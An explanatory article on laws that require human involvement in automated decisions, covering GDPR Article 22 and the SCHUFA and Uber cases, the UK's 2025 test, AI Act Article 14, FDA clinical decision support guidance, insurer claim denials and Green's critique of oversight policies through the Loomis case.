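Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice when the car commits a traffic violation. The cars must have a voice link that lets emergency workers reach a remote human operator, and companies must direct their fleets away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.

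Remote assistants can help a waiting car with a situation its software can't handle, but only if the software detects the problem. The software in Tempe detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. No assistant could have received a request, understood the scene and sent a useful answer in that time, so protection against sudden dangers still has to come from the car's design.

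## Legal requirements for human involvement in automated decisions

Lawmakers can require a person to review a loan application because the decision can wait a day, but the same requirement would be useless for a car about to hit someone. In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use those systems to assign people to do so.

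### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects for those people or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
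- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Human involvement can therefore matter both when a decision is made and afterwards. If a person takes a real part in the original decision, Article 22 does not apply, because the machine did not decide alone. When the law does allow a machine to decide alone, human review at the request of the person affected is a safeguard.

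This gives organisations a reason to have a person sign off on decisions just to escape the restriction, which is why the European data protection authorities issued their 2018 guidance against token human involvement. In a 2019 summary of that guidance and its own, the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation and must weigh up and interpret it.

### Scores that lenders rely on

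SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

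In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases".

The CJEU read "decision" broadly partly because a narrow reading would have left no one both obliged and able to explain OQ's score. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, since calculating a score would not have counted as a decision, and the lender could not have explained it, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not know about it or object.

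After this ruling, two companies cannot avoid Article 22 just by having one calculate the score and the other sign the refusal. But the CJEU accepted the German court's finding that lenders relied heavily on the score, and did not set a threshold for how much reliance is enough. It is unclear whether Article 22 would apply if a bank refused, say, 70% of applicants with low scores.

The ruling also depends on how often lenders follow a score, not how carefully they consider it, although lenders who review scores carefully may still follow most of them. This hardly mattered for OQ, because a score that determines the outcome in almost every case needs explaining however carefully lenders review it.

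### Uber's two reviewers

A Dutch case tested what a company must prove about its reviewers. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious activity, a specialist team was then supposed to investigate, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and found the human involvement meaningful, according to the law firm De Clercq in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

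The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber's internal rules required the team to examine facts beyond the software's output, but Uber did not show how the team had influenced these three decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber also could not supply examples or figures for cases in which a conversation with a driver had settled the matter, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

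The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible. An interview is useful evidence but an imperfect test. A company could interview every driver and ignore the answers, while a diligent investigator might find conclusive proof of fraud in the trip records without speaking to anyone. More generally, the appeal shows that a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did in the particular case, which a written procedure does not provide.

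In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account closures. The investigation began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL. This time the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber is appealing and says people are involved in these decisions today.

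In a further claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software chooses which driver to offer a ride to and sets the driver's pay for it. No employee could realistically review each of these decisions. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to fit the decisions into one of Article 22's exceptions or change how it makes them.

### The UK's statutory test

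The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring. The new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

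The Act also changes the rules for decisions that fail the test. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". For example, a British bank can now usually let software refuse loans by itself, provided the bank tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data.

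Ministers can change the definition by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a much weaker test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A process would pass even if the clerk who could reject its scores never looked at them, so this test requires only formal control.

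For everyone else, the ICO looks for a person who has real influence before the decision takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It found that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were in practice solely automated.

The ICO also does not count the designers of a scoring tool as human involvement in a hiring decision, because they finish their work long before anyone applies for the job. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, by contrast, a designer's influence can be enough for meaningful human control. The legal test is narrower because it protects the individual affected by a particular decision, and designers cannot reconsider that person's application because they never see it.

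Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, thinks the law needs strengthening. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. According to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not sufficient" for meaningful involvement.

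The ICO had long held the same view. The committee goes further and describes the reviewer it wants. According to Crick, the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. A loan clerk who sees the score before the file might often fall short of this demanding standard, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

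The committee's findings do not change the law. The government made no commitments by its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Article 14: building a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act applies whether or not a machine makes the final decision. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act calls a system's developer the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. Human oversight mandates were already common before the Act became law. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that contained one.

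**Paragraph 1** requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the aim of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or reduce risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". This covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. The paragraph does not settle who is responsible for harm that still occurs.

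Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of loan software might build a screen that shows which facts lowered an applicant's score, and instruct banks to have clerks compare those facts with the applicant's documents.

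**Paragraph 4** lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The last two items give the overseer power, and the others mostly concern information and competence. The trials on heart sounds and on doctors in Pakistan with AI training suggest that the items on malfunctions and automation bias will be the hardest to achieve. Overseers could still miss most errors even if a provider supplied every warning the paragraph calls for.

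Nothing in paragraphs 1 to 4 requires a person to approve each output. A supervisor on the loop may be enough.

Paragraph 5 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the fields where a false match could do the most harm.

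If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker just copies the first, the figure stays at 20%, which is why the word "separately" matters. The rule also increases mistaken rejections. If each checker independently rejects 10% of true matches, the pair rejects 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Uber's fraud team also needed two people to agree, but that did not persuade the appeal court that either had made a difference.

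### Who does the overseeing, and from when

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody specifies who these people are or how to enforce the rule. The Act does leave the choice to the deployer, so a bank could appoint a senior lender or a new clerk and argue that either was competent. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the Act sets no minimum.

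Article 14 also sets no required rate of catching errors. The EDPS's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A regulator who adopted that definition would have to measure results, while one who followed the text of Article 14 might accept a good interface and a trained operator as sufficient.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

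| High-risk AI | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A system for a listed use is exempt if it was on the market before its compliance date, unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

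### One loan refusal under both laws

Elena applies online for a €10,000 loan. The bank's software fails to read three of her payslips, treats those months' salary as zero and scores her 38 out of 100. The bank lends to people who score at least 50. Jonas, a clerk, sees the score and the word "refuse", and signs after 20 seconds.

The refusal clearly affects Elena significantly, so whether Article 22 applies depends on Jonas's role in the decision. He did not look at her payslips or weigh the score, so his signature would probably count as a token gesture. If so, the refusal was solely automated, and it is unlawful unless the bank can rely on an exception. If the bank relies on a contract or on Elena's consent, she can demand that a person review the decision, and she can point out the missing salary. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the refusal. As Hennis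 points out, buying the software from a supplier would not release the bank from its duties. If the score came from an agency like SCHUFA, the agency might have duties too.

Now suppose Jonas spends ten minutes on the file and has full authority to approve the loan, but refuses it because he assumes the software had a good reason for the zeros. Elena is no better off, but she loses the right to contest the decision under Article 22, which no longer applies because a person took a real part in it.

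Article 14 could have helped Elena before she applied. If the software showed only a score, its provider may have failed to give overseers a way to interpret the output. If Jonas had no training or no authority to disagree, the bank failed to staff the role properly. A regulator could act on either failure without waiting for a complaint, and correcting it would help every later applicant. Article 86 of the Act would also let Elena ask the bank to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if Jonas had reviewed her file. But if the provider and the bank had done everything the Act requires and Jonas still trusted the zeros, the refusal would not breach the Act.

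| Situation | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas signs on the score alone | Probably solely automated, so the bank needs an exception | A breach if poor design or staffing is to blame |
| Jonas reads the file but trusts a wrong score | Does not apply | The system must help him stay aware of automation bias, but he need not catch the error |
| The software refuses loans without a clerk | The bank needs an exception and must provide safeguards | Allowed if people can oversee and stop the system |
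| The software was on the market before 2 December 2027 and nobody has substantially modified it | Applies as usual | Exempt |

A bank that learns its clerks are rubber-stamping decisions can give them the time and information to review each case, or it can remove them and look for a legal exception. British law makes removal easier, since the bank usually needs only to provide the safeguards. Elena might prefer removal, because a bank that admits its software decided alone must let her challenge the refusal, and she could then show someone the three payslips.

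## Clinician review of medical AI

European law requires organisations to provide human reviewers for many important automated decisions. In the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, the doctor can check the basis of its advice. In health insurance, some state laws allow only a clinician to deny payment for care.

### Four criteria for escaping regulation

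Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The US medicines and devices regulator explains how it interprets the Act in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
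2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

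The first two criteria separate raw data from findings that doctors already discuss with each other. A single blood glucose result and a radiologist's written report are medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern and the radiologist's scan is an image. Software that reads mammograms therefore fails the first criterion, even if a doctor could easily check its work.

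A product that fails any criterion is a medical device, so its maker has to follow the FDA's rules for devices. This often means showing the agency evidence that the product is safe and effective before first selling it.

The fourth criterion thus lets a doctor's review replace the regulator's. But it requires only that the maker intend the software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, regardless of how many wrong ones they catch. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review that basis. If doctors accept an exempt product's advice without checking it, the agency hasn't examined it either.

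### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and it made a minor correction later that month. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the new version would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington thinks the new version changed less than his statement suggests.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options, even if only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

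Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's summary, describes such software as potentially exempt. Covington more accurately reports that the FDA has kept its old reading of the statute but promised not to act on it in these cases. The FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate". Even so, patients may have lost little protection, since ranked lists misled the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues more than single diagnoses did.

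The FDA used to exclude software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion and now excludes it under the fourth, because a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for review. The practical effect is much the same. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart trouble may qualify for the new leniency, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. Developers still have to guess where "time-critical" begins between these two examples.

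The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. It argues that people rely on software more in an emergency because they cannot consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency still cites only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. That is weak evidence, but newer trials with doctors support the basic concern. They also suggest that having more time protects doctors less than the FDA assumes. The doctors in the Pakistani trial faced no emergency, and the planted errors still misled them.

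### Two products put to the test

A doctor would see little difference between two of the FDA's examples. Each produces a list of options from a patient's medical record, and neither is for emergencies. One lists treatments for kidney failure, following published practice guidelines. The other lists possible next steps after a yearly mammogram, using an algorithm that its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites.

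| Criterion | Kidney-failure treatments | Mammogram follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Passes: uses the diagnosis and test results | Passes: uses the radiologist's report, not the image |
| 2. Medical information | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Passes: offers options | Passes: offers options |
| 4. Reviewable basis | Passes: names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits them and flags missing data | Fails: does not adequately disclose its inputs, its data or the main variables behind its advice |

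A kidney specialist can open the guideline, confirm that the patient meets the condition for a treatment, and notice that a test result is missing. A doctor who uses the mammogram tool might see "consider an ultrasound" without learning whether family history, breast density or something else prompted it. The doctor could work through the case from scratch, but would then be making a new decision rather than reviewing the software's.

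The mammogram tool might pass if its maker disclosed more. Disclosure would not be enough for a program that sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and the fourth because the doctor has to act at once.

### What is the "basis" of a machine-learning output?

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language a program's inputs, its general method, the data behind that method and the validation results. The doctor should also see what is known and unknown about the particular patient, and how the software applied its logic to them. The FDA does not require doctors to follow the calculation itself, and it lists machine learning as one possible method, so an AI product could in principle meet these recommendations.

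These recommendations combine reasons to trust the software in general with reasons for its advice about a particular patient. Validation results provide the first kind but do not explain why the software recommended a biopsy, for example. Software that follows clinical guidelines can provide both, because a doctor can repeat its reasoning by hand. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables, and a list of the five most influential gives only a simplified description of what it did. The doctor can check that those five facts are correct but can hardly tell whether the model weighted them sensibly.

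Another pair of the FDA's examples suggests a more workable meaning of "basis". Two programs, one for cancer and one for depression, rank approved treatments by their results in a database of clinical studies. The cancer program passes because it identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient, while the depression program fails because it does neither. On this reading, the basis is evidence that would justify the recommendation, regardless of how the software produced it. A doctor can judge such evidence with ordinary medical training, much as they would judge a colleague's suggestion.

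A language model could support a recommendation by citing a trial and the patient's latest blood test. The doctor could verify both and still be misled, since the model might leave out a second trial that found the opposite. A thorough review would include looking for evidence the model omitted, which takes much longer than checking its references.

Developers cannot be sure the FDA would accept this approach. Covington points out that the agency presented the guidance as being about AI but did not explain how AI products can meet the criteria or how it will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians.

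### Who may refuse to pay for care?

American health insurers often refuse claims on the grounds that a treatment is not medically necessary. Many also require *prior authorization*, which means the patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment.

In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed claim refusals in batches. Cigna's software had flagged these claims because the diagnosis was not on the company's list of accepted diagnoses for the treatment. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

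Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that no one went without care because it reviewed claims for routine, low-cost services that patients had already received. Patients could still be billed for those services, however. The doctors had formal control over the refusals, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file.

Several states now allow only clinicians to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. A California law in force since 2025 bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent judgment. Insurers can still let software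 approve claims, since wrong approvals cost them money but don't deprive patients of treatment, as wrong denials can.

These laws describe a better review than the one ProPublica found, but they set no minimum time for it. A Georgia bill, which the American College of Surgeons (2026) summarised in February, would instead require a licensed clinician's agreement to each denial and a reasonable effort to discuss the case with the treating clinician or a colleague who knows it. That conversation could supply facts the software never had, and it would take longer than the 1.2-second reviews ProPublica found.

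State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, an arrangement that covers most Americans with insurance through work. A federal bill, the Doctors Not AI Act, would cover these plans too. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 1 September 2026. The bill would require a licensed professional "exercising independent clinical judgment" to make every decision that care is not medically necessary, according to *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026), from Tom Barrett's office. Insurers would have to disclose their use of AI, keep its output in the claim record, and let patients see the documentation.

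Keeping a record of the AI's output could matter more than requiring the doctor to decide independently, because a signature can appear to satisfy that requirement. A court or regulator could use the record to compare the AI's output with the doctor's decision across thousands of claims. *HR 10210* (2026), on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, shows that the House sent the bill to three committees on the day it was introduced and that neither chamber has voted on it.

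### Medicare's trial

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, rarely required prior authorization in its traditional form. On 1 January 2026, it began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Private companies in the trial use AI to assess requests for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse.

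Licensed clinicians must finalise every denial, and patients can appeal. But the companies earn a percentage of the money the trial saves, which gives them a reason to deny requests. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes the companies' real incentive is to get each decision right the first time. The agency will monitor denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial. How well this oversight works depends on whether CMS can recognise wrong denials, particularly those that patients never appeal.

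CMS and Humata, one of the companies, declined to disclose how Humata's algorithm works or their financial terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The digital rights group EFF has sued for more information. It doubts that a clinician's review is a sufficient safeguard, given automation bias.

Delays may cause some of the harm even when nobody denies a request. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who gets a regular spinal injection for back pain. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic and learned that he now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, after a total of ten hours of driving. A rule requiring clinicians to review denials could not have helped him, because nobody denied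 his request.

### Pressures on the reviewing doctor

A doctor treating patients has more reason than an insurer's employee to check the software's recommendations closely, but may have little time to do it. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and needs three minutes to check the basis of one recommendation for each. That would take an hour a day, or five hours in a five-day week. The median respondent to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care, so the checking would take a seventh of that time.

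Doctors mostly use AI to save time. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed used it at work, mainly for documentation and summaries. Under the FDA's new guidance, a program may turn a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, as long as the radiologist reviews, revises and finalises it. But checking the draft against the findings reduces the time saved.

Doctors can risk liability both by following AI advice and by rejecting it. American malpractice cases usually examine whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same situation. "The software recommended it" is a weak defence if the advice departed from accepted practice. But if a doctor rejects advice that turns out to be right, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the doctor ignored a correct warning.

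Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this second risk is real. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, jurors judged doctors more favorably if they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care. Rejecting an AI's advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way.

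These were short written cases, and few real verdicts on medical AI exist to compare them with. If real juries reason the same way, a doctor who doubts an AI's alarm has a legal motive to order another test anyway. That may be right for a suspected bleed, but across thousands of false alarms it would lead to unnecessary tests and leave doctors with little practical freedom to override the AI. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey named clear liability rules among the things that would help them adopt AI.

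### What patients want

Patients seem to value a clinician's ability to override medical AI. Gallup found in November 2026 that over half of American adults would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Patients were more open to this than healthcare providers assumed, and more comfortable with it than doctors were (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

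A survey of 3,488 adults the previous June seems to contradict this. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and only 30% were comfortable. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since Gallup's respondents could assume that a clinician would be able to override the AI.

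How much autonomy respondents would give AI also depends on the stakes. In the June survey, 26% would let AI translate for a patient entirely by itself, but only 5% would let it decide insurance claims that way, and 46% wanted AI to have no part in those claims.

Neither poll shows how much review people have in mind. Someone who wants a clinician to be *able* to override the AI might accept a doctor who never does, or might expect one who studies every case. Patients can't judge which they are getting unless somebody tells them that AI was involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of Americans consider it extremely or very important that their healthcare provider tells them when AI is used.

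### Systems that act without a clinician

American regulators let some medical software act alone. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's retinas. The software then directs the patient either to an eye specialist or to another screening in 12 months, without a clinician interpreting the photographs first.

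The software analyses images, so it fails the first of the four criteria and is a medical device. Its maker therefore had to show how it performed without a doctor's help. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have the disease at that level. The software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 90 of the other 900. A specialist would examine everyone referred and correct the false alarms, but nobody would look at the 13 missed patients until their next screening. This may still be much better than the alternative, because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist.

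Other safeguards take the place of clinician review. The FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the software rejects photographs that are too poor to assess. Its manufacturer carries malpractice insurance for its performance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures, so a family doctor would not be liable for the software's judgment.

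Prescribing is the newest area. In January 2026 Utah announced that it had temporarily relaxed its rules for a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The software questions the patient and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, and the pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers the software's decisions.

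Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can work without individual review. This is a sensible way to find common faults but is less reliable for rare ones. If the physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (using the standard 95% confidence approximation of 3/*n*, here 3/250). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. Continued spot checks and reports of harm would have to reveal any faults that did not appear in the first 250 renewals.

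A physician originally chose each drug, so the renewal software only decides whether that choice is still appropriate. The danger is that the patient has a new condition, such as pregnancy or a failing kidney, and does not know about it or does not mention it. It is also unclear how federal rules apply. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals as a medical device, but Covington notes that the agency's 2026 guidance does not address prescription renewals by AI.

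## The objection that human oversight legitimizes flawed algorithms

American law lets a doctor's review of some medical software replace the regulator's review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) objects to similar policies in government, arguing that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require and that requiring it anyway legitimizes faulty algorithms.

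### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents from around the world and sorted them by what they ask of people.

| Approach | Number | Type of document |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All passed or proposed laws |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance papers, 10 documents on risk-scoring tools |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 passed or proposed laws, 5 guidance papers |

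Green chose the risk-scoring tools, used in criminal justice and child welfare, because they were controversial. The sample was therefore not random, and its numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because a token human sign-off is enough to avoid them. They also don't cover many of the most disputed cases, in which judges and social workers already make the final decisions. Many of these laws let people request a human review afterwards, but this only helps those who know about the right and can afford to pursue it.

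Policies that stress discretion assume that people will use it well. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers greatly overestimated how often the system's matches were correct. American judges made the opposite mistake by often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

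None of the seven policies that require "meaningful" input defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Most judges already have that authority. Explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm can make them trust its wrong answers more. Weighing all the relevant information is hard because a score changes what people pay attention to, even if they don't simply follow it. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

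### From safeguard to excuse

Green's second flaw follows from the first. It can develop in five steps:

1. Critics show that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased.
2. The agency replies that a person makes the final decision.
3. Officials, courts and the public worry less, so the agency adopts or keeps the algorithm.
4. The reviewers miss many of its errors.
5. When an error becomes a scandal, the agency or the vendor blames the reviewer.

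Suppose an agency's staff wrongly refuse 600 of 10,000 benefit claims a year. A vendor offers software that would wrongly refuse 1,000, which the agency would never accept without human review. But the agency assumes that reviewers will catch half of the errors, leaving 500, and buys the software. The reviewers catch only a fifth, leaving 800, so claimants are worse off than if the agency had not bought it. A study that compared the software with and without reviewers would find that oversight helped, but would miss the harm done by buying the software.

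Green has a simple response to agencies that expect staff to override an algorithm often: improve the algorithm or stop using it.

The third step has the least direct evidence. Green infers it from official documents and court rulings, not from a comparison of agencies with and without an oversight requirement. It is still plausible. Laux cites 2021 research in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that a human was in the loop. The EU also hopes that oversight will build trust and so encourage people to adopt AI, according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, and this aim is reasonable if the oversight works.

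### Loomis: a secret formula and a judge's discretion

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that compares defendants with similar offenders and rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales.

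The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited them, together with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years of initial confinement followed by five years of supervision. He appealed, partly because the company treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not challenge how it had produced his scores.

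Eric Loomis lost his case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin acknowledged serious doubts about COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool used in his sentencing. Nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and a ProPublica analysis had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, which its developer disputed. The court allowed judges to consider the scores if they received written warnings, did not treat a score as decisive, and explained which other factors independently supported the sentence. It expected them to "exercise discretion" in each case. It also noted that Loomis's judge had said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

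Green sees a contradiction here, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use scores that may not change any. This is slightly unfair to the court, since a judge could weigh a score among other factors and let it tip a close case. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack drew roughly this distinction between *considering* COMPAS and *relying* on it.

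Judges may use a score to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but not to determine whether that person goes to prison. This distinction is very hard to enforce, partly because the two questions are almost the same for many defendants. A judge may also sincerely but wrongly report that a score made no difference, because people often do not notice such influences.

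Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from the company that made it. Because they could not assess the software properly, they left the problem to trial judges, who knew no more about the formula than the justices did. The company, equivant, publicised the ruling in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", but also quoted the court's condition about proper use.

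### Allegheny: a better case for the reviewers

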